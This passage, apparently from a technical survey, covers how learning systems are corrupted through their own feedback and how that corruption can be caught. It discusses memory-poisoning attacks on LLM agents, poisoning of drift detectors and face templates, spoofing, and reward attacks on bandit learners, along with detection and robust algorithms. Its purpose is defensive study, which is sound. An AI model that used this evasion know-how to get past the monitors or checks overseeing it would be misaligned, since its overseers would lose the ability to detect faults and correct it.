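The differences between the two checks are too small and inconsistent to favour one. Neither weakened the protection against the original attack. The automatic tests don't need a person to supply an example, and they did better on requests to add several members at once, succeeding on 8 of 10 compared with 3 of 10. Part of the remaining loss came from the agent refusing requests that the rule already allowed, which no check on the wording of rules can prevent.

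Checks can also reduce ordinary performance. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent scored 37.0 per cent when a language model screened its records, below the 40.5 per cent it scored with a fixed store. An operator with only a weak check may do better to keep a small set of verified records and add nothing.

Testing a record again before reuse would give the system another chance to catch what the first check missed. Srivastava and He suggest scoring each retrieved record for safety risks and suppressing the dangerous ones, though they have not tested this either. In a related method, Xiong and colleagues track how well tasks go when the agent uses a record as an example, then delete records with poor results and those the agent rarely retrieves. Combined with selective storage, this improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything. It also helped when the tasks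 changed over time or the store had to stay small.

Judging records by their results works only if the system can recognise bad results. If an agent reuses a shortcut that skips validation, the next task may look successful too, and the record then gets a good score. The robot agent in *SEAR* would have had the same problem because its test was faulty.

Deleting rarely used records would not remove those in MemoryGraft, which the agent retrieved far out of proportion to their number. It could also delete the agent's only record of an unusual but important task. A simple age limit would act slowly. Wang and colleagues' attack still succeeded in 72 per cent of tool tasks after 50 harmless requests, and SED kept its over-broad rule during later normal use, with legitimate success recovering only to about 60 to 65 per cent. The copies that Yang and colleagues observed add to the problem because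 each has a newer date than the original. To remove a planted record completely, an operator would need to know which records the agent wrote after reading it.

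## How can the drift be detected?

An operator can remove a planted record or restore an earlier model only after noticing a problem. The simplest monitors track one number over time, such as an error rate, and raise an alarm when it changes more than chance would explain.

### Change detectors

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from industrial quality control that adds up deviations too small to matter individually. Let xₜ be the measurement at time t and μ its normal average. The detector computes

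Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Because S never falls below zero, a long good period can't mask a later bad one.

Suppose the owner of the mail filter normally reports 2 per cent of delivered messages as fraudulent, and the detector uses an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 3 percentage points:

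| Day | Reported | Reported minus 2.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.1% | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.4% | +0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.9% | +0.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3.2% | +0.7 | 3.6 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although a rule that reacted only to days above 4 per cent would have noticed nothing.

If the average rises by d points and stays there, the alarm takes about h/(d − k) days. A rise of 1 point takes 6 days to detect, and a rise of 0.6 takes 30. A rise of 0.4 is smaller than the allowance k, so S falls by 0.1 on an average day and keeps returning to zero. Only an unusual run of bad days would set off the alarm. A smaller allowance would catch this rise but cause more false alarms. An operator who recalculates μ from recent data every month makes the problem worse, because an increase of 0.4 points a month could go unnoticed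 each time and add up to 4.8 points in a year.

ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, doesn't need a fixed normal value. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how ADWIN divides a window of recent results into an older and a newer part and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. The window grows while the data are stable, which helps to reveal smaller changes. For example, at an error rate of 5 per cent, chance alone can produce a difference of 2 percentage points when each part has 1,000 results, but rarely more than 0.2 points when each has 100,000.

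Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that, for the usual ways of choosing the two windows being compared, some real changes leave no difference between them. For example, if both windows cover exactly a week, each contains the same mixture of working days and weekends, so a harmless weekly cycle goes undetected. Hinder and colleagues used this in a water network, where one-week windows mainly picked up a leak and one-day windows reacted to weekends. An attacker could hide a change in the same way. Combining detectors with different windows makes that harder, because the attacker has to evade all of them.

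No choice of window helps if the labels used to calculate the error rate are wrong. Suppose the mail filter delivers 1,000 messages a day, of which 20 are fraudulent, and the owner reports all 20. Later, 100 of the 1,000 are fraudulent, but they look official and she still reports only 20. The true error rate has risen from 2 to 10 per cent, but the recorded rate is still 2 per cent, so neither CUSUM nor ADWIN can detect the rise.

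### Telling hostile from genuine change

When a standard drift detector finds a change, the system usually replaces its classifier with one trained on the most recent data. This is a sensible response to concept drift, but if an attacker has corrupted the recent data, the new classifier learns from the corruption. According to *Learn to Adapt* (2022), most research on drift detection assumes that new data contain little noise, that developers know the type and scale of the drift in advance, and that corrective feedback arrives immediately. Success-filtered learning under attack can violate all three assumptions.

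Korycki and Krawczyk studied what happens when someone injects false data that imitate a change. Such data can make the system adapt to a change that never happened, or slow or cancel its adaptation to a real one. If people label only the most unusual examples, false ones also take up their time, even if they recognise every one as false. A few scattered false examples may still look like outliers, but a coherent group that resembles a real new pattern is much harder to filter out.

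Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical examples along with their labels. It signals drift when the trend in reconstruction error in one batch no longer helps predict the trend in the next. To resist false data, it limits the influence of extreme examples on its training and ignores inputs it classifies as noise.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five standard ones on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. In one experiment, they gave between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples a random wrong label. Accuracy often fell almost to the level of guessing with the standard detectors, but never dropped sharply with theirs. The accuracy curves are better evidence than the summary score, which they define as a relative loss but then interpret as if higher values were better. In another experiment, they inserted between 10 and 100 false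 patterns of 250 examples each, and their detector again performed best on every stream.

These experiments mainly test resistance to noise, because the false labels were random and nobody adapted the false data to the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that genuine change becomes increasingly visible over time, while hostile data may come in bursts and usually make up a small share of the stream. But an attacker can supply a steady 5 per cent of the data instead of sending it in bursts, and someone holding another person's phone can supply nearly all the new data, not just a small share.

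An attacker may also target the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines a system in which one model classifies programs and another ranks them by how far they depart from the training data. Analysts inspect the highest-ranked programs, 500 in most of the experiments. To evade detection, malware must fool the classifier and rank low enough to avoid inspection. The two models differ in purpose and design, and some attacks that work on the classifier work poorly on the drift detector.

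But in this system the ranking also determines what the classifier learns next, because the operator adds the most unusual programs to the training set. An attacker can therefore mislead the classifier even when every label is correct, by submitting harmless programs that share an unusual feature with later malware. After analysts label these programs harmless, the retrained classifier may treat that feature as a sign of safety. Yang and colleagues assume that every added program comes from the attacker, which isolates the effect but exaggerates it compared with a system that also receives genuine samples.

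New data alone rarely show whether a change is hostile, so several groups look for signs of a specific kind of attack or failure.

### The direction of updates

A poisoned face template has to move towards the attacker's face, so its updates should keep pointing the same way. The test proposed by Lovisotto and colleagues takes the difference u between the template's centre and one new image, and the difference v for the next. It then computes

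cos θ = (u · v)/(|u||v|).

The result is 1 if both images lie in the same direction from the centre, 0 if their directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high value suggests poisoning. In two dimensions, for example, u = (3, 1) and v = (2, 1) give 0.99, while u = (3, 1) and v = (−1, 2) give −0.14.

Genuine images can also line up if the owner's appearance has changed. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore assembled over a million genuine updates in which the owner had facial hair, wore glasses, held their head at a similar angle or was of a similar age. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of hostile updates the test misses equals the share of genuine updates it wrongly flags. They summarise it as 7 to 14 per cent, but their detailed results range from 4.0 to 14.6 per cent across three recognition networks. The rate was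 highest for glasses, at 11.3 to 14.6 per cent, and did not exceed 7.6 per cent for any other factor. Sunglasses shift images in a consistent direction, probably because they were rare in the photographs used to train the networks.

With the test, the system caught over 99 per cent of attacks at the second injected image. At that point, it still accepted the attacker's ordinary face less than 6 per cent of the time. This detection rate is better than expected from the error rates for single updates, possibly because the first steps of an attack are especially well aligned.

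A false alarm does little harm if the lock only skips an update or asks for a passcode. However, the test compares consecutive updates, so genuine logins between the hostile images could hide the pattern. The experiments didn't cover this case, or an attacker who knew about the test and tried to avoid it.

### Disagreement with another sensor

Engineers can look for the same kind of persistence in a navigation filter's innovations, the gaps between its predictions and the reported satellite positions. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (Clements, Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) describes two ways to accumulate them. Innovation averaging squares the innovations, scales them by their expected size and averages them over a period. Measurement averaging averages the measurements first, then tests the result once. Innovation averaging hardly affects the filter,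 so engineers can add it to an existing system, whereas measurement averaging requires small changes to how the filter updates.

Squaring each gap between report and prediction discards its direction. Suppose ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre and spoofing shifts every gap by half a metre in the same direction. A plain average of the gaps differs from zero by three standard deviations after 36 reports, while an average of their squares needs about 290 reports to stand out as clearly. Both figures assume that the shift persists, and both tests lose their signal if the filter's prediction begins to follow the false positions.

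Earlier tests were rather slow. One that used accumulated innovations took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, and by then the reported position could be 75 metres off. Another, which compared satellite positions with readings from inexpensive motion sensors in a road vehicle, took three minutes.

Clements and colleagues reduced this to less than two seconds by comparing a much finer measurement, the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which shows movements of a few millimetres. Whenever a car hits a bump, its antenna moves slightly, and the motion sensors register the same movement. A spoofer can't predict these movements closely enough to reproduce them in a false signal. The test adds up the mismatch over ten measurements, which cover two seconds. Signals reflected off buildings also cause mismatches, so the researchers set their alarm thresholds using recordings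 from open and built-up parts of Austin, Texas. They tested the method by inserting artificial worst-case attacks into those recordings, not by spoofing a car over the air. Still, the method has an advantage over watching for longer, because the bumps provide evidence that the attacker doesn't control or know.

### Majority votes that stop changing

Language models trained on their own majority answers have no second sensor. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, look for a warning in how the vote changes. For each question they compute the flip rate, the share of the last W training steps in which the majority answer changed:

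F = (number of changes in the last W steps)/W.

If the majority answers in six successive steps are 12, 15, 12, 15, 15 and 15, the answer changes in three of the five transitions, so the flip rate is 0.6. If 15 remains the majority answer for three more steps, the rate over the last five transitions falls to zero. Calculating the flip rate doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate tended to peak early and collapse before test accuracy visibly fell. They use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the interval in which a correct minority can still win. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 per cent of samples while votes were changing often, and in only 3.3 per cent after the changes stopped.

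A falling flip rate is ambiguous because votes also settle when the right answer wins. The method therefore records whether a question ever had a high flip rate. If it did, and recent samples now agree strongly, the system treats the question as high-risk and skips some of its updates. This can also slow learning on a question that has settled on the right answer. While votes are still changing, the system reduces the rewards and gives a small reward to losing answers with at least a quarter of the votes.

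The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score across four mathematics tests from 42.3 per cent with plain voting to 45.5, and the small Llama model's from 24.1 to 29.2. A competing method did slightly better on Llama, at 29.6. Lin and colleagues also report that plain voting made Llama worse at 53.8 per cent of the MATH-500 questions and taught it only 0.2 per cent. But Llama's overall score on that test rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, which would be impossible if it now always failed the questions it had got worse at, so it must still have answered many of them correctly some of the time.

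The method works best when the model starts with 30 to 70 per cent accuracy. If a wrong answer has the majority from the start, the majority may never flip, and no method can reliably detect the error without outside evidence.

### Testing updates on trusted examples

A developer who has some examples with trustworthy answers can test for drift more directly. The developer applies each proposed update to a copy of the model, compares the copy with the current version on those examples, and discards the update if performance falls. The learner must never train on these examples. Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm cutoff is similar to this test because it reacts to rejected genuine data.

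This test can miss small losses too. With 500 trusted examples and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A loss of 0.1 points in one night would be too small to detect, but 30 such losses would add up to 3 points. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed early one, so that the baseline doesn't get worse along with the model.

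The examples also have to cover the behaviour at risk. If a corrupted model fails on one message in a thousand, there is a 61 per cent chance that a random set of 500 contains no such message. In the face-template experiments, a set of the owner's own photographs would have shown almost nothing, because the lock kept accepting the owner. Photographs of other people would have helped only if they included the attacker or someone similar. Random examples are good for measuring ordinary performance, but detecting targeted corruption requires cases chosen with likely attacks in mind.

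A set of trusted examples can become less reliable for detecting drift if the developer uses it heavily. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) distinguishes a learner's internal feedback from the judgement of an observer outside the system. The observer can test a copy of the learner without affecting the original. Schaul points out that learning can't correct the feedback, even though feedback can correct the learner's behaviour. When the developer uses a test to choose which updates to keep, the result becomes part of the feedback, and after thousands of choices the model may fit the quirks of that test. The developer could detect this with a second set of examples that is never used to choose updates.

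### When any observation may be false

All these monitors need at least one partly reliable signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves what happens when a learner can't assume it has one.

In their model, a learner moves between a finite number of states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner observes C(s, R(s)), where the corruption function C may be different in every state. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. Its regret, written Reg, is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment. The theorem concerns worst-case regret over a class M of environments. It assumes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that M allows every true reward function and every corruption function. For any policy π, starting state and length of time,

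Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ max Reg(M, π′),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the true rewards are 1 − R(s) but a different corruption function produces the same observations. Suppose a robot always observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. In one environment these observations are true, and in the mirror image the hall is worth 1 and the kitchen 0. If the robot spends 70 of 100 steps in the kitchen, it loses 30 points in the first environment and 70 in the second. The two losses add up to 100 however the robot splits its time, so the larger one is always at least 50, which is half of what the worst policy loses.

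The same argument limits detection. A monitor that has access only to these observations receives identical data in both environments, so it must raise an alarm as often when the rewards are genuine as when they are corrupted.

This "no free lunch" theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that learning usually fails. Everitt and colleagues find it unsurprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. Its practical use is to make designers state which kinds of corruption they rule out.

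An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states are corrupt, most states have fairly high rewards and the learner can move freely. Even a learner that knows about the possible corruption and tries to allow for it can end up in the worst state permanently. With ten risky states, it loses 0.9 points per step out of a possible 1. This happens because each state is the only source of information about its own reward, so the learner has nothing to check a false reward against.

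### Feedback about somewhere else

Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting the learner get information about states it isn't in. For example, a person can evaluate a recorded situation later, away from the faulty sensor that affected it.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, at most one of which corrupts observations. From either state, the learner sees both states' rewards, and each time they are 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. If either reward were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so both rewards must be true. An ordinary learner sees each state's reward only from that state, so either reward could be false, but not both.

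More generally, suppose the learner receives corrupt observations in at most q states. It can find the true reward of every state if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With q = 3, observations from seven different states are enough, because at least four are correct and therefore agree. The theorem also requires that the learner can keep reaching all the states. Under these conditions, the learner's regret per step approaches zero over time.

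Without the limit on q, all the observations could be false in a consistent way, and the learner again couldn't distinguish honest from corrupt feedback. Sixty-four answers from the same language model, or several memory records copied from one planted record, could all be wrong in the same way, so they don't count as separate observers. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption plausible for sensor faults that depend on where the learner is, but suggest analysing mistakes in human judgement differently.

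Kumar and colleagues likewise let a learner ask about actions it has not taken. In their hypothetical example, before recommending an addictive game, an assistant could ask whether the user wants such recommendations. The user would answer before the game had influenced them, though the answer could still be wrong for other reasons.

### What makes a reference independent

A reference needs protection from the attacker as well as the learner. Freezing a judge protects it from the learner's updates, but not necessarily from an attacker who supplied its training examples. Separate equipment isn't enough by itself either. For example, a phone's second satellite frequency provides little protection if the chip relies on the first to find the second.

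The reference must also be accurate about the outcome, and its mistakes shouldn't coincide with the learner's. The user trial before the GPT-4o update failed the second requirement because it measured approval, as the new training signal did. The reference also has to reflect changes in the world, or concept drift will look like corruption. For the mail filter, the courier's record of parcels reflects such changes.

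Such evidence need only cover a sample of decisions. If 1 per cent of accepted outcomes are wrong, a person who carefully checks 300 of them chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The sample should include some rejected outcomes too, because the mail filter also blocks genuine notices.

### After an alarm

The first response to a serious alarm should be to stop updating the model, because further training may deepen the error. The system can often keep running in the meantime, with a person reviewing risky decisions. A navigation system needs another way to find its position, or a safe way to stop. If independent evidence shows that the change that triggered the alarm was real, the operator can let the model adapt to it.

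If the evidence confirms corruption, the operator should restore an earlier state. The version from the day before the alarm is usually too recent. In the CUSUM example, the alarm came on day 7, but the sum was last zero on day 2, so the corruption probably began around day 3. A slower drift may have started long before that, so it is safer to test saved versions against the independent reference. If performance fell steadily, the operator can test the middle version and keep halving the remaining range, which takes about six tests for 64 versions.

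Template systems can recover in a similar way. The system that Lovisotto and colleagues simulated removes hostile images from the template when the direction test flags consecutive images. They also describe an earlier method by Biggio and colleagues, which restores the previous centre if a series of updates quickly moves the centre outside a set region.

Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't repair the data, and if the operator retrains it on the same accepted examples, it will learn the same error again. Before retraining, someone has to re-examine the examples accepted after that version was saved, correct the wrong labels where possible and remove the bad examples that can't be corrected. Anything the corrupted model produced in that period, including pseudo-labels and memory records, also needs checking. This is possible only if the system has kept a log of what it accepted,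 where each item came from and which version of the model evaluated it.

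## How much corruption can an online learner be proved to withstand?

Designers can also build a learner so that a limited amount of corruption does only limited damage, whether or not anyone notices the corruption. Much of the theory concerns the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A website that picks one advertisement for each visitor faces this problem.

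Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a version with corrupted feedback. Each option has a fixed average reward, and single rewards vary around it between 0 and 1. In every round an adversary may change the rewards before the learner sees one of them. The attack's size in that round is the largest change to any option's reward, and the total over all rounds may not exceed the corruption budget C:

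Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C,

where rₜ(a) is the true reward of option a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) is the altered one. One of their examples is click fraud, in which bots make searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and then don't click on it, so that it looks unpopular.

The aim is to keep regret low. Regret here is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The "no free lunch" theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that no learner can guarantee low regret if the amount of corruption, C, is unlimited.

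### How 443 false rewards cost 400,000

A standard method for honest rewards works by elimination:

1. The learner tries all remaining options in turn.
2. After n trials of each, it computes every option's average reward and a confidence radius of √(2 ln T/n), where T is the total number of rounds.
3. If one option's average is lower than another's by more than their two radii combined, the learner discards it for good.
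4. It carries on with the options that are left.

Suppose a learner chooses between two options, with average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, for a million rounds. If all rewards are uncorrupted, the learner discards the worse option after trying each about 691 times. Each trial of the worse option loses 0.4 on average, so the total regret is about 276.

Now an attacker replaces the better option's reward with 0 in each of its early trials. Its average is then 0, while the other's is about 0.5. The two radii add up to 0.5 when n is 32 ln T, or about 442, so the learner discards the better option after 443 trials of each. It plays the worse option for the remaining roughly 999,000 rounds and loses about 400,000 in reward. The attacker needed a budget of at most 443, which is less than 0.05% of the number of rounds.

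This learner fails because it makes an irreversible decision on a small early sample and then collects no evidence that could overturn it. This is the most extreme form of the hot stove effect. The learner does take failures into account, and its statistics are sound for uncorrupted data.

### Attacks of logarithmic cost

Other popular methods never discard an option, but they are hardly safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on two of them. The first, ε-greedy, usually chooses the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks one at random. The second, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options tried less often, and chooses the option with the highest total.

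The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior option and sees each choice before deciding whether to alter the reward. It leaves the target option's rewards unchanged and lowers the reward whenever the learner chooses anything else. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to do so in nearly every round. Lowering the other rewards requires less intervention as the attack succeeds, because the learner chooses those options less often. The total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, so an attack over 100 million rounds requires roughly twice as much total change as one over 10,000.

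In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, the ε-greedy learner chose the worse of two options 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. In another of 10 million rounds, UCB chose the worse option in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 times without it. The attacker didn't know the options' true average rewards and estimated them along the way. But Jun and colleagues let it change a reward by any amount, which isn't possible where a reward can only be a click or no click.

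When the attacker knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, the total corruption needed to attack UCB falls to the order of √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives another attack of that order and the first proof that such attacks need some minimum amount of corruption.

### Allowing for a known budget

If the learner knows an upper limit on C, Lykouris and colleagues show that a small change to the elimination method is enough. Falsified rewards with a total of C can move an average of n trials by at most C/n, so the learner adds this to the radius:

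√(2 ln T/n) + C/n.

With C = 443, the attack in the example fails. The learner is very unlikely to discard the better option and, ignoring chance, it discards the worse one after at most about 5,200 trials of each. Its regret is then about 2,100 instead of 400,000. When nobody attacks, however, its regret is about 1,540, compared with 276 for the plain method, because it now needs about 3,850 honest trials of each option.

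Operators rarely know C. Guessing too low removes the guarantee, and guessing too high makes the learner waste trials on bad options.

### Several learners at different speeds

To do without a known budget, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T elimination learners side by side:

1. In each round the algorithm picks one learner at random. It picks learner ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, so the second acts in a quarter of the rounds, the third in an eighth, and so on. The first takes all the rest.
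2. Only that learner chooses an option and updates its averages.
3. When a learner discards an option, all the faster ones must discard it too.
4. If the chosen learner has no options left, it uses one that a slower learner still keeps.

The adversary has to set its false rewards before it knows which learner will act, so the third learner, which acts in one round out of eight, receives only about an eighth of the corruption. In the two-option example with C = 443, that is about 55, far too little to make it discard the better option. With the plain method's radius, it discards the worse option within about 15,000 rounds. It then overrules the faster learners that the adversary has deceived, and the loss up to that point is at most around 6,000.

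The proven bound is much weaker than this estimate. Let K be the number of options, Δᵢ the gap between option i's average reward and the best one, and S the sum of 1/Δᵢ over all the inferior options. With probability 1 − δ, regret is at most of the order

S · [KC log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ).

For two options, C = 443 and δ = 0.01, the corruption term alone is about 800,000, even with the unspecified constant set to 1. Always choosing the worse option would lose only 400,000, so the formula gives no useful guarantee at this scale. It is still useful for showing that the bound on regret grows in proportion to C and only with powers of the logarithm of T.

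### A method that gives bad options another chance

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler method with a better bound. They called it BARBAR, for "Bad Arms get Recourse" (an "arm" is an option). It divides time into epochs that grow roughly fourfold in length. In each epoch, the number of times it tries an option is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the option's gap as estimated in the previous epoch. An option that looked bad gets few trials but is never dropped. Because each new estimate uses only the latest epoch's rewards, false rewards from long ago lose their influence.

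Regret is then at most of the order

KC + S · log T · log((K/δ) log T).

The newer bound adds the corruption budget as a separate term, while the earlier bound multiplied it by S and two logarithms. The difference matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. If the gap is 0.01, S is at least 100, so the earlier bound multiplies each unit of corruption by at least 100.

The published version is still more a mathematical construction than a practical tool. With two options, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, its constants require about 10,600 trials of each option in the first epoch. In the running example, this loses over 4,000 in reward before the method reaches any conclusion. So many trials also make 443 false rewards nearly harmless, since they could lower the better option's average only from 0.90 to about 0.86.

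Gupta and colleagues constructed a case in which BARBAR loses an amount proportional to KC, so a better analysis of the same method couldn't remove the factor K. They showed that other methods avoid this factor under extra assumptions, for example if the learner knows C or the best option's average reward. The factor also disappears if all the corruption comes at the start, because the learner can restart elimination every time the number of rounds doubles. In the running example, these restarts would limit the loss from the early attack to about 2,900. But an attacker who saved its 443 false rewards for the last restart, at round 524,288, would still make the learner lose about 190,000.

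### Why no learner can beat C

Gupta and colleagues also give a short proof that some loss is unavoidable. One option always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it comes up heads. The swaps use a budget of C on average. During those rounds the options look identical, so any learner, even one that knows C in advance, picks the wrong one half the time and loses C on average.

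As a result, a fixed share of false feedback causes a fixed loss per round for as long as it continues. If an adversary can falsify 1 per cent of a million rewards, C is 10,000, and no method can guarantee a loss much below that. As with Kloft and Laskov's limit of v/(1 − v), the attacker's share of the data matters more than how long the attack lasts.

### Tsallis-INF, and whose rewards count

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, appear to do better than this limit. Their method needs to know neither C nor T, and it doesn't discard options or divide time into epochs. It keeps a running estimate Lᵢ of each option's total loss, where loss means 1 minus the reward. When it chooses an option, it divides the observed loss by the probability of that choice, much as Ensign and colleagues' filter gave less weight to incidents in heavily patrolled districts. (A refinement makes these estimates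 less noisy.) It then chooses option i with probability

wᵢ = 4/[ηₜ(Lᵢ − x)]²,

where ηₜ = 4/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option's probability therefore falls with the square of its estimated disadvantage. After 10,000 honest rounds of the running example, the method would still try the worse option about once in 6,600 rounds, so an option that attackers have discredited can recover.

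Its expected regret is at most of the order

S log T + √(C · S log T).

Here C appears under a square root. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) lowered the second term further, by a factor of about √(log T/log(T/C)), which is 1.7 for a million rounds and C = 10,000.

The square root doesn't contradict the coin-toss proof, because the bound for Tsallis-INF uses the rewards after the adversary has changed them, while the proof uses the true rewards. In the coin-toss example, both options have an average reward of ½ after the swaps, so the learner loses nothing by the first measure but loses C by the second. Which measure is right depends on the application. If an obstacle near a restaurant really spoils the meal, the diner experiences the changed reward. When some clicks are fraudulent, the advertiser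 cares about the real ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that the true rewards are usually what matter in the applications that motivated the problem.

Converting from one measure to the other adds at most 2C. With the constants that Masoudian and Seldin print, we can then compare three methods on the running example, counting true rewards:

| Method | Regret without corruption | Regret under any attack with C ≤ 443 |
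|---|---|---|
| Plain elimination | 276 | up to about 400,000 |
| Elimination with a wider radius (C known) | about 1,540 | up to about 2,100 |
| Tsallis-INF (C unknown) | at most about 850 | at most about 2,100 |

The figures for elimination do not account for chance, while those for Tsallis-INF are proven limits on the average loss. The average loss can be low despite a small risk of a very large loss, which is why Lykouris and colleagues preferred bounds that hold with high probability. The Tsallis-INF bound also assumes that only one option is best.

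Standard methods can fail when conditions fluctuate, even if no rewards are falsified. Zimmert and Seldin built environments where all options improve or worsen together while the gaps between them stay the same. UCB and Thompson sampling lost nearly a constant amount per round in these environments, while Tsallis-INF's total losses grew only logarithmically.

All these results assume that each change is limited in size and that the changes together stay within a total budget. *CRIMED* (2023) instead studies corruption that occurs at random and can be arbitrarily large.

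### When the attacker sees the choice first

In Lykouris and colleagues' model, the adversary knows the probability of each choice but must fix the false rewards before the learner chooses. In Jun and colleagues' model, the attacker acts after the choice, and only the reward it changes counts toward the total corruption. Whether most of the guarantees hold depends on this difference in timing.

Suppose Tsallis-INF faces the two options from before, and an attacker sets the reward to 0 every time the learner chooses the better one. The learner then sees average rewards of 0 for the better option and 0.5 for the other. Tsallis-INF's guarantee holds for these altered rewards, so the learner will choose the truly better option no more than about 1,700 times in a million rounds. The attacker therefore changes the rewards by a total of about 1,500 and causes a loss of almost 400,000. If the attacker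 had to commit before seeing each choice, the same attack would require a change of 0.9 in every round, or 900,000 in total.

Jun and colleagues prove the general version. If a learner's regret grows logarithmically on honest rewards, an attacker who sees its choices and knows the gaps in average reward between options can mislead it by changing the rewards by a total amount that also grows logarithmically. Better algorithms can't prevent this, because the attack relies on the learner being good at its task.

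The wider confidence radius still works against an attacker who sees the learner's choice first, because it relies only on the total amount of corruption, C, that reaches the learner. Elimination tries the options in a fixed order, so the attacker could always predict the next choice. However, the learner has to know C, and it loses more when the feedback is honest. Randomisation protects the learner with smaller extra losses, but only if the attacker has to act before seeing which option the learner picks. That is usually true of someone who submits fake reviews in advance, but not of someone who controls the channel that carries the rewards back to the learner.

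### A threshold that aims for a fixed error rate

Bandit learners choose actions. Other systems only adjust how cautious they are, and for one such method the effect of hidden failures is easy to calculate exactly. Online conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a list of possible answers and tries to make the list omit the right one at a chosen rate a, say 10 per cent of the time. An image classifier, for example, gives each label a score that is higher the less likely the label seems. The list contains every label with a score up to a threshold r. After each image, the system changes the threshold:

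- If feedback reports that the list missed the true label, r rises by η(1 − a), which makes later lists longer.
- If feedback reports a success, r falls by ηa, which makes them shorter.

With a = 0.1, one miss raises the threshold as much as nine successes lower it, so the two effects balance when one report in ten is a miss. The method requires no assumptions about how the images are chosen, but the reports must be true.

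Suppose a share q of the misses is reported as successes. The threshold still settles where a share a of the reports are misses. If the true miss rate is m, the reported rate is (1 − q)m, and so

m = a/(1 − q).

When half the misses go unreported (q = 0.5), the true error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. At q = 0.8 it reaches 50 per cent. From q = 0.9 upwards, the lists can be wrong every time without reported misses exceeding the target. The reported error rate stays at 10 per cent until q reaches 0.9, so the system appears to be meeting its target to an operator who monitors that rate.

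Reporting successes as misses has the opposite effect. If a share f of successes is also misreported, the true miss rate settles at m = (a − f)/(1 − q − f). Successes are nine times as common as misses at the start, so errors that affect both equally create far more false misses than false successes. With 5 per cent of all reports flipped at random, the true miss rate falls to 5.6 per cent. With 10 per cent flipped, it falls to zero, because the lists grow until they contain every possible label, which makes them useless.

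Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analysed such errors without assuming any pattern in them. Let H be the number of hidden misses and F the number of false ones among T reports. If scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(B + η)/(ηT) + |F − H|/T + max{aH, (1 − a)F}/T.

The first term is present even when feedback is uncorrupted, and it vanishes over time. The second measures the imbalance between hidden misses and false ones, which cancel each other out. The third accounts for how far false reports may have pushed the threshold outside its useful range. The bound is quite tight for hidden misses. With q = 0.5 and 10,000 reports, 1,000 misses stay hidden, and the last two terms add up to 0.11, while the real difference is 0.10.

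### Repairing the threshold

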